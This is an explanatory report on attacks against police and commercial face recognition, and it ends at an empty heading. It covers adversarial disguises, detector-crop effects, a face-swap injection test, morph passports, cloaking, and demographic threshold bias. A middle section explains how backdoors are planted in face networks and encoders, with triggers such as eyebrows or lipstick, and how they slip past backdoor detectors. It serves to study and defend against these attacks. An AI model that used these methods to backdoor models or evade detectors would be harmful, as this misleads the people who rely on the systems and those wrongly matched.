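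Petrelli and colleagues conclude that calculated digital perturbations work well on images but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition. Their evidence is indirect, since they never tested a calculated pattern. They tried uncalculated versions of published attacks, such as a mask with a false nose and mouth or one face projected onto another, and these failed. This suggests that the published attacks depended more on the calculation than on the object. The face-paint experiment described earlier is more direct evidence, because the same pattern worked far less well on real skin than in simulation. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026), which tested 31 million patterns against surveillance software, also reports significant gaps between simulation and real use.

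### The same disguise on different faces

White light washes out the nose and outline of a pale face, which probably explains the halo hat's success with white participants. Petrelli and colleagues say it made black participants easier to recognise, but by their own figures the lit hat reduced accuracy for black participants from 88% to 75% in 2023, a difference of one person out of eight.

In a statistical model of one older combination, across all conditions, the odds of correct recognition compared with black participants were about 40% lower for white participants and about 77% higher for brown participants. Skin colour may not be the reason, because the white volunteers were colleagues aged from their twenties to their seventies, while the others were students, nearly all under 35. A white participant could also be confused with 21 others in the same group, and a black participant with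 only seven. The results are a good reason to test a disguise on the people who will wear it, but not a sound basis for ranking ethnic groups by how easily they are recognised.

A disguise can also cast suspicion on an innocent person. The 54 combinations misidentified white participants as one bearded brown man 55 times when they walked past bare-faced and about 950 times when they wore disguises. There were ten times as many disguised clips, so the rate rose by roughly 70%.

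### What happens between the camera and the network

An attacker may know which network a system uses and still fail, because the network receives the face detector's crop, resized, and not the original picture. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, the attack lowered the score by 0.5 because every change matched the sign of its weight. If a shifted crop makes a share q of the changes push the wrong way, the drop shrinks to

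0.5 × (1 − 2q)

The score falls from 0.8 to 0.55, barely below a threshold of 0.6, when a quarter of them are wrong, but it does not fall at all when half are wrong.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. The researchers altered the stored photographs with three attack methods, then searched with unaltered ones, to simulate people protecting their pictures before posting them online. The attacker knew the recognition network (ArcFace) but not always which of seven face detectors ran before it.

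When the attacker had guessed the detector correctly, 99% to 100% of the altered images escaped a match. The lowest rate was 22%, when the attacker had calculated the changes for the MediaPipe or Centerface detector and the system used OpenCV. In the other direction, changes calculated for OpenCV succeeded at least 90% of the time against all the other detectors. Many other mismatches made almost no difference. Changes calculated for YOLO always or nearly always worked against RetinaFace, because the two crop faces in much the same way. The method of resizing had little effect.

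Even the right detector can weaken an attack, because the added noise shifts the box it draws around the face. In one test, the new box overlapped the old one by about 94%, but the average similarity between the altered picture and its original rose from −0.58 to −0.30, leaving the attack considerably weaker, though still strong.

Attackers can prepare for unknown preprocessing. When Croft and colleagues calculated the changes over several random crops and resizings, the success of one method against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. They drew those crops from the same detectors that they used as targets, so the attack could still be less effective against a commercial detector the attacker has never seen. Keeping preprocessing secret makes an attack's outcome less predictable, but a police force should not count on it as a defence.

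### Frames, compression and thresholds

A moving person gives the software several chances. Suppose a disguise works in 80% of frames and each frame is independent. The chance that it works in ten frames running is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Real frames resemble one another, so the true figure would lie between 11% and 80%. This affects the snood and goggle results, because Petrelli and colleagues labelled each clip with the name that got the most votes. A person correctly recognised in three frames out of eleven could still count as missed, but a live police system could raise an alert on any one of those three, so the results may make evasion look easier than it would be in front of a police van. The effect is reversed for impersonation, because every extra frame is another chance of a false match.

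Compression removes fine detail, which weakens faint adversarial patterns but also makes face matching less accurate. Petrelli and colleagues avoided CCTV recordings because they expected compression to reduce accuracy whatever people wore. They infer that live police software receives the video before compression. A detective who searches with a saved CCTV still often has to use a compressed image. Neither Petrelli's team nor Croft's measured whether compression helps attackers or the police more.

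An operator can also raise the threshold after an attacker has designed a pattern, which makes impersonation harder but evasion easier. Croft and colleagues used a threshold that would match one in twenty pairs of strangers, far looser than any sensible police setting. Their evasion attacks would probably have succeeded more often at a stricter threshold.

### Attacks that fooled commercial services

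In *AdvFaceGAN*, Huang (2025) fooled face comparison services run by Aliyun, Tencent and Face++ without knowing how their software worked. In the imagined attack, an employee sends the office a new photograph for the door system. The photograph shows an accomplice, but it has been altered to resemble both of them. If the system accepts it and stores it under the employee's name, the accomplice can use the door without a disguise. A spoof check would not detect this, because a living person is standing at the door.

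Huang calculated the changes on open networks and tested them on ten source faces and 100 target faces. The looser threshold in the table would produce a false match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between strangers, and the stricter threshold in one of every 10,000.

| Service | Matched the target, looser | Matched the target, stricter | Matched both people, looser | Matched both people, stricter |
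|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 93.5% | 79.3% | 89.6% | 62.1% |
| Tencent | 88.2% | 76.5% | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| Face++ | 95.3% | 89.8% | 84.4% | 68.3% |

The columns for both people matter most because the plan works only if the picture resembles both the employee and the accomplice. A failure rate of about 60% at the stricter setting is still serious for a door. Other methods' success rates fell much more. Images of AT3D, the 3D-printed mask design described earlier, matched the target on Aliyun 48% of the time at the looser threshold and 11% at the stricter one. An older method that had succeeded every time on networks the attacker knew succeeded at most 2.7% of the time on the three services at the stricter setting.

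The services also recommend a third threshold, ten times stricter again, which Huang did not test. It might have made a large difference, because in Huang's worked example the altered picture scored between 69% and 73% against the employee's three stored photographs, below Aliyun's strictest recommended threshold of 75%. The British live system is thousands of times stricter than any threshold in the table.

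The attack also avoids the hardest step, getting a pattern past a camera, because Huang uploaded image files. It is therefore a poor model of someone walking past the cameras on a police van. It is more relevant to databases that accept pictures from the public, such as passport databases. Police take custody photographs themselves, so the attack would not work there without an insider's help. Altered pictures also worked best when the two people shared a gender and had similar skin tones.

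### The face swap at Waterloo station

At the RSAC security conference in San Francisco in March 2026, Jake Moore described a test in a London railway station. Moore advises the security company ESET and used to work in police digital forensics. According to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's own news site, he added himself to a facial recognition watchlist and walked through the monitored area while software replaced his face in the camera feed with Tom Cruise's, and the system never flagged him. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* identifies the station as Waterloo and the recognition software as Corsight.

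This was an injection attack, which changed Jake Moore's face in the video but not in person. It shows little about how well the matcher works, because a matcher that receives Tom Cruise's face should not identify it as Moore's. The system failed because it did not detect that the video had been altered.

Moore had talked to the station's security staff about running a controlled test, and a lawyer friend helped him avoid legal trouble. Neither account gives the terms of any agreement or explains how the face-swap software got access to the feed. If someone with authorised access connected it, the test skipped the hardest part of the attack, since a wanted person would first have to break into a camera, a cable or the network behind them.

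There is also no mention of whether the system flagged Moore when his face was unaltered, so it is hard to be sure that the face swap caused the miss. WeLiveSecurity adds that UK police use the same system, but a police installation may protect its video differently. The algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested for the South Wales and Metropolitan forces came from another supplier, NEC. This was a single demonstration by a company that sells security products, with no published number of attempts. The demonstration may also be older than the conference talk, since *Facing reality* (2025), a National Cyber Security Show programme entry for April of that year, already advertises a watchlist test by Moore.

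Moore's other test is more worrying for banks. He made a fictitious face, injected video of it into a bank's identity check and opened a real account. He then closed the account and told the bank, which blocked the method. Customers who apply from home use their own cameras, so an attacker posing as one doesn't need to break into anyone else's equipment.

### Crimes on record, and crimes that leave no record

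Two reported criminal cases involved attacks on face recognition outside the laboratory. *The Living Dead*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Wang, 2023), described two young men who hacked a local bank's face recognition system in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. A 2020 prosecution involved criminals who had exploited face recognition on a government website since 2018 to produce fake tax invoices. Neither case involved a police camera or a border gate, and two examples cannot show how common such crimes are.

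Fraud is more likely than evasion to be discovered, because a bank loses money or a victim complains. A person who evades a live police camera triggers no alert and leaves no stored face data. In a retrospective search, police cannot distinguish a successfully disguised suspect from one who was never in the database. About a quarter of British searches returned no possible match, and these may include both.

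Police statistics count the people the cameras caught. The Metropolitan Police say live facial recognition has helped them arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces in a pilot at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). These counts don't show whether the system missed anyone on the watchlist or whether nobody on it passed the cameras.

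Obvious disguises are more likely to draw police attention. During the Metropolitan Police's early trials, officers intervened when a person covered their face while walking past the cameras. The Canary's *The Met's dangerous experimentation with facial recognition technology is causing significant concerns* (2019) quotes the trials' independent reviewers, who objected to treating avoidance as suspicious because people cannot freely consent to a scan if refusing it attracts the police. A wanted person who wears a snood or paints their face could therefore be stopped because of the disguise.

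The National Physical Laboratory used volunteers whose identities it knew, so it could count how many the system failed to recognise, which would otherwise go unseen. Repeating the test with disguised volunteers would directly measure evasion on the street.

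## Can the models and databases behind face recognition be tampered with?

Someone who tampers with a face recognition system beforehand may not need a disguise in front of the camera. Whoever supplies or edits the training pictures can teach the network something false. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who handles the file before the police receive it could change them. A member of the public can sometimes get a misleading picture into a reference database just by applying for a passport.

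### How a backdoor gets into a network

Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, describe the usual method. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a style of make-up, and a target to impersonate. They add the trigger to a few training pictures of themselves and label those pictures with the target's name. Training adjusts the network to match as many pictures as possible to their labels, and the easiest way to fit the doctored ones is to treat the make-up as a sign of the target. The trained network recognises the attacker correctly without the make-up but returns the target's name when the attacker wears it.

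A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so someone checking the data has no wrong labels to notice. The attacker takes a picture of the target and alters it faintly so that the features the network extracts from it resemble those of the attacker wearing the trigger. The picture still looks like the target to a reviewer, but the network learns from it to link the trigger to the target's name. Wahida and colleagues altered only about 10 to 17 pictures in each of their datasets.

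An accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Suppose a network gets 99% of ordinary test pictures right, and one picture in 10,000 contains the trigger that activates the backdoor. Even if the backdoor works every time, measured accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, about a tenth of the sampling error in a test with 10,000 pictures. The testers would have to present the trigger on purpose, and they don't know what it is.

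Poisoning requires write access to the training data, which an employee, a data supplier or a cloud service might have. Many of these experiments attack networks that sort faces into a fixed list of names, but a police system compares embeddings of people who were never in the training data. A backdoor in such a system therefore helps an impersonator only if the trigger moves the embedding close to that of someone in the reference database.

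### A backdoor in the spoof check

The spoof check that runs before some matchers is also trained on data. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make two such checks accept a particular photograph shown on a screen. They hid the facial features of that photograph in training pictures of living people, with almost no visible change, and kept the pictures' correct label, "live". A check trained on these pictures could then learn to treat the hidden features as a sign of life.

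The table shows the method's main results on two public datasets, SiW and OULU-NPU. The error rate is the average of the share of spoofs accepted and the share of living people rejected.

| Spoof check and test | Live training pictures replaced | Error before | Error after | Chosen photograph accepted as live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, trained on prints, tested on screens (SiW) | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
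| PatchNet, varied poses and expressions (SiW) | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| PatchNet, different cameras (OULU-NPU) | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

The attacker had to replace at least half of the live pictures. Someone with that much control over the data has nearly as much access as the developer, and could probably find a simpler attack. STDN's error rate rose by half in the table Iwamatsu and colleagues give, though they describe it as almost unchanged, and a buyer comparing versions would notice the increase. The PatchNet result on SiW is more worrying, because the check appeared slightly better after the attack.

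### Eyebrows, lipstick and glasses as triggers

Developers often build their products on an encoder, a ready-made network that turns faces into embeddings. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) showed how a dishonest supplier could retrain such an encoder before passing it on. The encoder in the experiment had been trained on unlabelled pictures, a method known as self-supervised learning. The supplier needs the encoder, a collection of face pictures (24,939 in the experiment) and a few examples of the target, but does not need to know what the customer will build.

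The retraining had four goals:

- Any face with the trigger gets an embedding close to those of ten pictures of the target group.
- Those ten pictures keep their original embeddings.
- So do ordinary faces without the trigger.
- A face with the trigger gets a very different embedding once someone adds random noise to the picture.

The last goal is new. Some detectors add noise to a picture and measure how much the output changes. They can detect an ordinary backdoor because its output hardly changes, but the retraining removes that sign.

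Chen and colleagues used software to draw the triggers onto pictures. In a test that sorted faces by race, 99.8% of pictures with thickened eyebrows ended up in the category the attacker had chosen. The figure was 98.7% for red lips, 96.1% for glasses and 81.9% for a beard. Accuracy on ordinary faces was 76.9% with the eyebrow backdoor, compared with 76.3% for the untouched encoder.

Sorting faces by race, age or emotion is a different task from identifying someone. The test closest to a police search had the encoder rank stored pictures by their similarity to a query. With the backdoor, 93.5% of triggered queries returned someone from the target group among the first five results, compared with 48.7% for the same pictures with the untouched encoder. Any member of the group counted as a success, so the experiment doesn't show that the attacker could pass for one chosen person. The backdoor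 also lowered correct first-place identification of ordinary faces from 50.9% to 43.9%, a loss that a careful accuracy test would detect.

The attack worked about equally well on the four racial groups for which the team could measure it, with success rates from 99.1% to 99.7%. There is no figure for White because it was the target category. Ordinary accuracy for the dataset's catch-all group, "Others", was only 27%, but it had been 28% before the attack. The test used one target category and one set of labels, so it doesn't rule out larger differences elsewhere.

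Chen and colleagues are more concerned about people who carry a trigger without knowing it. Thick eyebrows, lipstick, glasses and beards are common, and their prevalence varies with age, gender and culture. If one of these features sets off the backdoor, an innocent person could be matched to someone else, and this could happen to some groups more often than others. The team did not measure how often it would happen. The triggers in the study were drawn using a fixed procedure, and real eyebrows may not resemble them closely enough. Strong blurring and JPEG compression also weakened the attack considerably, so it might fail on a poor-quality CCTV image. The team has not yet tested the attack with real make-up in front of a camera.

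### Can anyone find a backdoor?

FIDA got past several detectors, some by small margins. SymND, which uses the noise test, cut the success rate of a version without the fourth goal from 99.7% to 1.2%, but the full version still succeeded 99.8% of the time. DECREE tries to reconstruct the smallest possible trigger and raises an alarm if the trigger's size score is below 0.1. The FIDA encoder scored 0.11, so a slightly higher threshold would have caught it.

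Other detectors caught the attack but also flagged too many harmless pictures or models. DeDe flagged 4,557 of 4,558 triggered pictures, but also 4,538 of 4,741 ordinary ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, it found about 10% of the triggered pictures. BARBIE, which examines the model instead of single pictures, flagged every backdoored encoder and more than half of the clean ones. A repair method called MIMIC trains a fresh network to imitate the suspect one on trusted pictures. It cut the attack's success rate to between 3% and 46%, depending on the task, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points.

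Wahida and colleagues report much better results for TrueBiometric, the defence they published in August 2025, with 100% for both detection and correction. It uses five commercial AI models that can describe images to check each picture for stickers, odd make-up and other suspicious details. If at least three of the five find something, the system treats the picture as poisoned and adds calculated noise to cancel the trigger, instead of discarding the picture.

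The team tested detection on 100 pictures from each of three datasets, one of which contains aeroplanes and birds rather than faces. The vote caught every poisoned picture, but it also wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures of celebrities in one face dataset and 1 of 83 in the other. The perfect detection score is weak evidence because the first face dataset had only 10 poisoned pictures and the second had 17. A detector that catches 90% of triggers would catch all ten about a third of the time. The prompt given to the models also mentions lipstick and glasses as possible signs of tampering. Chen and colleagues warn against this because ordinary people would then set off the alarms.

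The 100% result for correction means even less. The method changes the picture step by step until a network trained only on clean data gives it the right name. It therefore needs both a clean network and the right name, but police search a database because they don't know the name. It uses the same gradient method as targeted adversarial examples, which can make a network give most chosen answers for most pictures. At best, the correction could help a developer clean up a training set whose labels are reliable.

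### Editing the finished model

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) made a trained network fail to recognise a person of their choice without using any training data. They changed only the network's last layer, with a single matrix multiplication. The person's own unaltered face triggers the failure. The attacker needs the model file and some pictures of that person, but doesn't have to know the match threshold or who is in the reference database.

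Embeddings of one person all point in roughly the same direction. Call the average direction v, a list of numbers with length 1. The edit removes from every embedding y the part that points along v:

y′ = y − (y · v) v

Suppose the embeddings of two pictures of the person each have 0.9 of their length along v, and the rest, about 0.44, points in unrelated directions. Their similarity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a clear match. The edit leaves only the unrelated parts, so the similarity drops to 0. Other people's embeddings are nearly at right angles to v, so the edit barely changes them. If the embeddings of two pictures of a stranger have a similarity of 0.8 and each has just 0.05 of its length along v, the edit lowers their similarity to 0.7995.

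A similar edit makes the system match two different people to each other. It removes the direction in which their average embeddings differ, so the two averages coincide. A further adjustment tightens the combined cluster of embeddings.

Zehavi and colleagues tested this on FaceNet, which represents each face image as 512 numbers. When they edited the model to hide ten celebrities one at a time, it failed to match two pictures of the same celebrity in 97.0% to 98.3% of cases. Hiding all ten in one model lowered the success rate for each by at most about one percentage point. When they edited the model to merge Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, it matched them as the same person 98.5% of the time. Accuracy on everyone else usually fell by less than 0.05%.

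This would be far more convenient for a wanted person than a disguise, because they would look normal to an officer. An innocent person merged with a suspect could be stopped repeatedly without anyone being able to explain why. A test with volunteers, like the one by the National Physical Laboratory, would miss the tampering unless the hidden person were one of the volunteers. Police would have a better chance of detecting it by comparing several known photographs of each person on a watchlist, because a hidden person's photographs would no longer match each other.

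Zehavi and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again as an improved version. Developers often retrain just the last layer for a new task, so a change there looks normal. The basic edit leaves one of the 512 directions empty, which a check of the last layer's weights can detect. The researchers also designed a variant that passes this check. A buyer can compare the file with a trusted copy, but this doesn't help if the supplier made the edit.

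It is unclear whether any police system contains a backdoor. In all these experiments, the researchers themselves tampered with the models, and none of them examined a system that police use. The accuracy figures that police and suppliers publish cannot show whether a system has a backdoor, for the reasons above.

### One photograph, two people

Attacks on the reference database can be much simpler. One method uses a morph, a single photograph that blends two or more faces. *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical fraud, in which an accomplice with no criminal record applies for a passport with a morph of their own face and a criminal's. The passport is genuine, and both can travel on it.

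A simplified calculation shows why one picture can match two people. Assume that blending two photographs also blends their embeddings, which is only roughly true of real networks. If a and b are the embeddings of the two people, both of length 1, and c is the similarity between them, an equal blend scores

√((1 + c) / 2)

against each. For two people with no resemblance at all, c is 0 and the score is 0.71, which is above a match threshold of 0.6.

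An equal blend may look wrong to the official who handles the application, so fraudsters weight the image towards the accomplice. Di Domenico and colleagues give 30% as a typical share for the criminal. At that share, the criminal's score falls to 0.39, too low for a match, if the criminal and accomplice look unlike each other (c = 0). If they already look somewhat alike (c = 0.4), the criminal scores 0.67 and the accomplice 0.95. The best accomplice is therefore someone of the same sex as the criminal and of similar age and appearance. Such a person is also the hardest for an official to tell apart from the picture.

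*Printed and Scanned* (2026) reports that 96.2% of the morphs from one widely available tool matched both people. After the morphs were printed and scanned, as happens with paper applications, the share was 97.2%. Printing and scanning probably smooth away the fine traces of blending but leave the broad shape of the face, which would make a morph harder to detect without making it less effective.

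Mei Ngan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented its latest results at a workshop in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, leading developers' algorithms miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago but are little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs. This makes sense because a matcher that recognises people after ten years or in bad light has to tolerate differences between images, including those in a morph.

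NIST's ongoing public test, *FATE MORPH*, sets the threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between strangers produces a false match. Fewer morphs would match at the much stricter threshold of the British live system. As with Huang's altered pictures, the risk for the police comes from passport and visa collections, not custody photographs. If investigators searched such a collection with a CCTV image of the criminal, the software could return the accomplice's name.

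### How well do morph detectors work?

A single-image morph detector examines only the suspect photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris and nostrils. A differential detector compares the photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as one taken by the camera at a border gate. In NIST's August 2025 summary of the best results for both, single-image detectors found up to 100% of morphs, with a 1% false alarm rate, if they had trained on pictures from the same morphing software, but well below 40% if they had not. The best differential detectors found 72% to 90% across all types of software.

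Ngan told the 2026 workshop that one of the leading differential detectors would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine picture in a hundred. Suppose a million travellers pass through border gates and 100 of them, an invented figure, carry a morph. The detector would find 72 of these and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, say that nobody knows how common morphs are, and that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration checks. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which seems sensible with so many false alarms.

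A differential detector is also weakest at the passport office, which is the best place to stop a morph because it is not yet in a document. The person who turns up there is the accomplice, whose face makes up most of the picture. Di Domenico and colleagues tested four existing methods, and all of them made more errors as the resemblance between the two photographs grew. They propose first estimating whether the live person is more likely to be the accomplice, the criminal or an honest applicant, and relying more on traces of blending if the accomplice seems most likely.

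Ngan reports early signs that a one-to-many search of the reference database during passport renewal could also expose a morph, because the picture would score highly against two different people. The most reliable remedy is for officials to take the photograph themselves, so that applicants cannot submit a manipulated one.

### People who alter their own photographs

Some companies build face databases by copying pictures from the web without asking the people in them. Fawkes and LowKey are early tools for spoiling such databases, a practice often called cloaking. Before posting a photograph, the user runs it through software that makes small calculated changes, which move its embedding away from that of the person's real face but leave the person recognisable to friends. If the police later search the database with an ordinary CCTV image of that person, the cloaked picture should no longer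 come up. The user needs access only to their own photographs.

Published tests put the protection above 90%, but many of them left out the face alignment step that real systems use. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026 and found that most of the tests shrank the whole photograph to the size the network expects or cropped it roughly. The researchers then measured the protection from two methods with and without alignment. Aligning the faces cut the share of photographs protected from 54.8% to 24.3% for a standard method, but only from 92.9% to 86.0% for a method from their own earlier work. On three newer networks that neither method had used in its calculations, the standard method lost at least 90% of its protection and the researchers' method lost between 20% and 69%.

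Cropping removed very little of the pattern. Protection fell mainly because alignment enlarges the face by a different amount, so the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels it was calculated for. For the standard method, a shift of half a pixel reduced protection by up to 55 percentage points. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the calculation, protection on unfamiliar networks and one commercial system rose by 24 to 58 points. LowKey had already done this, but later developers dropped the practice. Cloaking can work better than these corrected results suggest if the designer accounts for the system's real processing steps.

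*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2022) argues that a company collecting photographs has a lasting advantage over users who alter, or "cloak", their pictures to prevent recognition. Once the company has copied a cloaked photograph, the user can't improve its protection. The company can keep the picture for years and process it again with each new network, so the cloak has to defeat every future model. The company can also use the public cloaking tool to produce training examples and teach a network to recognize faces despite the changes.

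This objection seems decisive for anyone who wants lasting anonymity, and the patterned snood's falling success against newer networks, described earlier, supports it. Wei and colleagues also rate digital alteration as more vulnerable to re-identification than methods used before or while a picture is taken. Cloaking may still make a database harder to build or delay a match, but it doesn't protect against the use of custody photographs or unaltered pictures posted by friends.

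## How does the match threshold link accuracy, bias and security?

A police force can change how its face recognition system behaves by moving the match threshold, without changing the model or the database. Raising the threshold reduces wrong matches and makes impersonation harder, but it also makes the system miss more wanted people and makes evasion easier. Any single threshold also produces wrong matches more often for some groups than others, because the system tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from those groups.

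### One setting, two attacks

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by the head of NIST's face tests, describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. Suppose a person scores g against their own reference picture and h against someone else's, and the threshold is τ. Then:

Evasion must lower the score by at least g − τ

Impersonation must raise the score by at least τ − h

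The amount the evader must remove and the amount the impersonator must add sum to g − h at any threshold. If g is 0.95 and h is 0.5, then at a threshold of 0.8 the evader must remove 0.15 and the impersonator must add 0.30. At 0.9, the evader must remove only 0.05, but the impersonator must add 0.40. Moving the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier by the same amount. Only a matcher that widens the gap between g and h makes both harder.

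The threshold makes no difference if the matcher never receives the attacker's face. A stricter or looser setting would not have exposed the face swap at Waterloo, for example.

### The test of the national database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the software that searches the Police National Database. The 401 test subjects came from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The reference database held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

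With no threshold, the system ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Rejecting people who are not in the database is harder, and the threshold makes a large difference to how well the system does this.

| Match threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
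| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

These averages hide large differences between groups. The next table gives the laboratory's rates as expected counts. "False" is the number of searches that return a wrong person, per 1,000 searches for people who are absent. "Missed" is the number that fail to return the right person, per 1,000 searches for people who are present.

| Group searched for | False at 0.80 | False at 0.85 | False at 0.90 | Missed at 0.80 | Missed at 0.85 | Missed at 0.90 |
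|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 31 | 87 |
| Asian | 40 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Black | 55 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 131 |
| Black women | 99 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 47 | 170 |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who is not in the database returns a false match about one time in ten. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the system misses 17% of Black men who are in the database, compared with 2% of Asian people. Wanted Black men would therefore be the most likely to escape a search at this setting, even without a disguise.

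Police search for both people who are in the database and people who aren't, and they don't know the proportion of each. If half of 1,000 searches were for people in the database, a threshold of 0.80 would produce about 14 false results and 5 misses. A threshold of 0.90 would produce no false results and about 41 misses.

The National Physical Laboratory found the differences between White and other subjects statistically significant at a threshold of 0.80, but their exact size is uncertain. The false positive rate for White subjects was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04%. The rate and its standard error are equal when one person accounts for every error in a group, so the often-quoted ratio of about 100 to 1 between Black and White women probably depends on one White woman's photographs. The gap is certainly large, but another sample could easily give a ratio of 30 or 300.

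### Why the same number is stricter for some people

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a guide to its results by group, explains that false positives vary between groups when an algorithm's scores for one group are shifted relative to another's. The shift can occur if the training images included too few people from a group. It occurs even with excellent photographs, whereas missed matches depend heavily on lighting and camera angle.

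The British figures give an idea of the size of this shift. At a threshold of 0.70, 11.6% of searches for White subjects who were not in the database returned someone. Interpolating between the thresholds the laboratory tested, Black subjects would reach the same rate at about 0.77, so a threshold of 0.70 is about 0.07 looser for them. A system normally cannot correct for this because it applies one threshold without knowing who is in the probe image.

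The number of people from each group in the database matters too. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an approximate formula:

FPIRᵢ ≈ n₁ · FMRᵢ₁ + n₂ · FMRᵢ₂ + …

FPIRᵢ is the false positive identification rate for someone from group i, nⱼ is the number of database entries from group j, and FMRᵢⱼ is the probability that two different people from groups i and j falsely match. In NIST's invented example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and a woman never matches a man. The formula gives a false positive rate of 20% for women and 0.8% for men, even though women are the minority in the database.

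The laboratory's database held equal numbers of Asian, Black and White images. According to the arrest figures in its report, about 83% of people arrested in England and Wales were White and 10% were Black, counting only those three groups. A database with that balance would contain nearly nine White images for every Black one, so searches for White people would have relatively more chances of error. That would narrow the gap measured at a threshold of 0.80 but probably not close it, because the measured rates differ by a factor of more than 100.

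### Who ends up on the list of candidates

In a retrospective search, a false match mainly harms the person whose custody photograph the system returns. The National Physical Laboratory therefore counted how often each demographic group came up first in searches for people who were not in the database. With no threshold, each of these searches still returns someone. When the searches covered all groups equally, 20% of the top candidates were Black women and 13% were White men.

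A threshold of 0.70 cut the share of searches that returned any candidate to 34%, but Black women now made up 37% of the top candidates and White men 4%. The threshold reduced wrong matches for everybody, but far more for White men. Per 1,000 searches, the number of White men wrongly returned in first place fell from about 130 to about 14, while the number of Black women fell from about 200 to about 126.

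These figures depend on whom police search for. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests, Black women's share of the top candidates at the 0.70 threshold fell from 37% to 9%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. But Black women were about 1% of those arrested, so their share of the top candidates was still roughly nine times their share of searches. White men were 69% of those arrested and 29% of the top candidates.

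A list without a threshold also makes evasion harder, because the evader has to score below strangers in the database rather than below a fixed number. In about two thirds of the laboratory's searches for absent people, no stranger scored above 0.70. Someone who had lowered their score to 0.70 would often still have come first in that database, but a search with a threshold of 0.80 would not have returned them. In a database of many millions, more strangers would outrank them, though they might still appear further down the list.

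Operators can also switch between the two approaches. Grother describes a search with the commercial system Clearview AI in which a threshold of 45 returns nothing and an optional second attempt at 42 returns two leads. Lowering the threshold may help find a disguised suspect, but it also removes the protection that the first setting gave to innocent people.

### Clean pictures and a small database

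The laboratory's photographs were much better than most CCTV stills. Its staff cropped them so that the eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and most subjects faced the camera. For 28 images with odd results, they marked the eye positions by hand, as a police operator can. All the pictures came from one data collection in 2022, so the test did not cover custody photographs taken many years before the search.

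Poor pictures can make both false matches and missed matches more common. Grother shows that very small images of different people can produce a high similarity score, and that both kinds of error increase as a head turns away from the camera. Moving the threshold can't fix both, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. NIST says poor pictures may widen or narrow the gaps between groups, depending on the algorithm.

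Size is another limit. The national database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly 106 times as many as the test. If comparisons were independent, a false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would grow to

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁶ ≈ 19%

Even zero false matches at 0.90 leaves some room for error. If 3,914 independent searches produce no false match, the true rate could still be almost 0.08%, which would become about 8% in the full database. The searches weren't independent, because each subject supplied about ten pictures, so the uncertainty is greater. The calculation could also overstate the problem, since NIST notes that some search algorithms keep their false alarm rate stable as a database grows.

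None of the subjects tried to deceive the system, so the test did not measure the success rate of any attack. The subjects did include one natural case of close resemblance, a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those of two pictures of one person. The National Physical Laboratory left out comparisons between them. For such a pair, g and h are almost equal, and no threshold can reliably separate them.

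### The threshold police raised and then lowered

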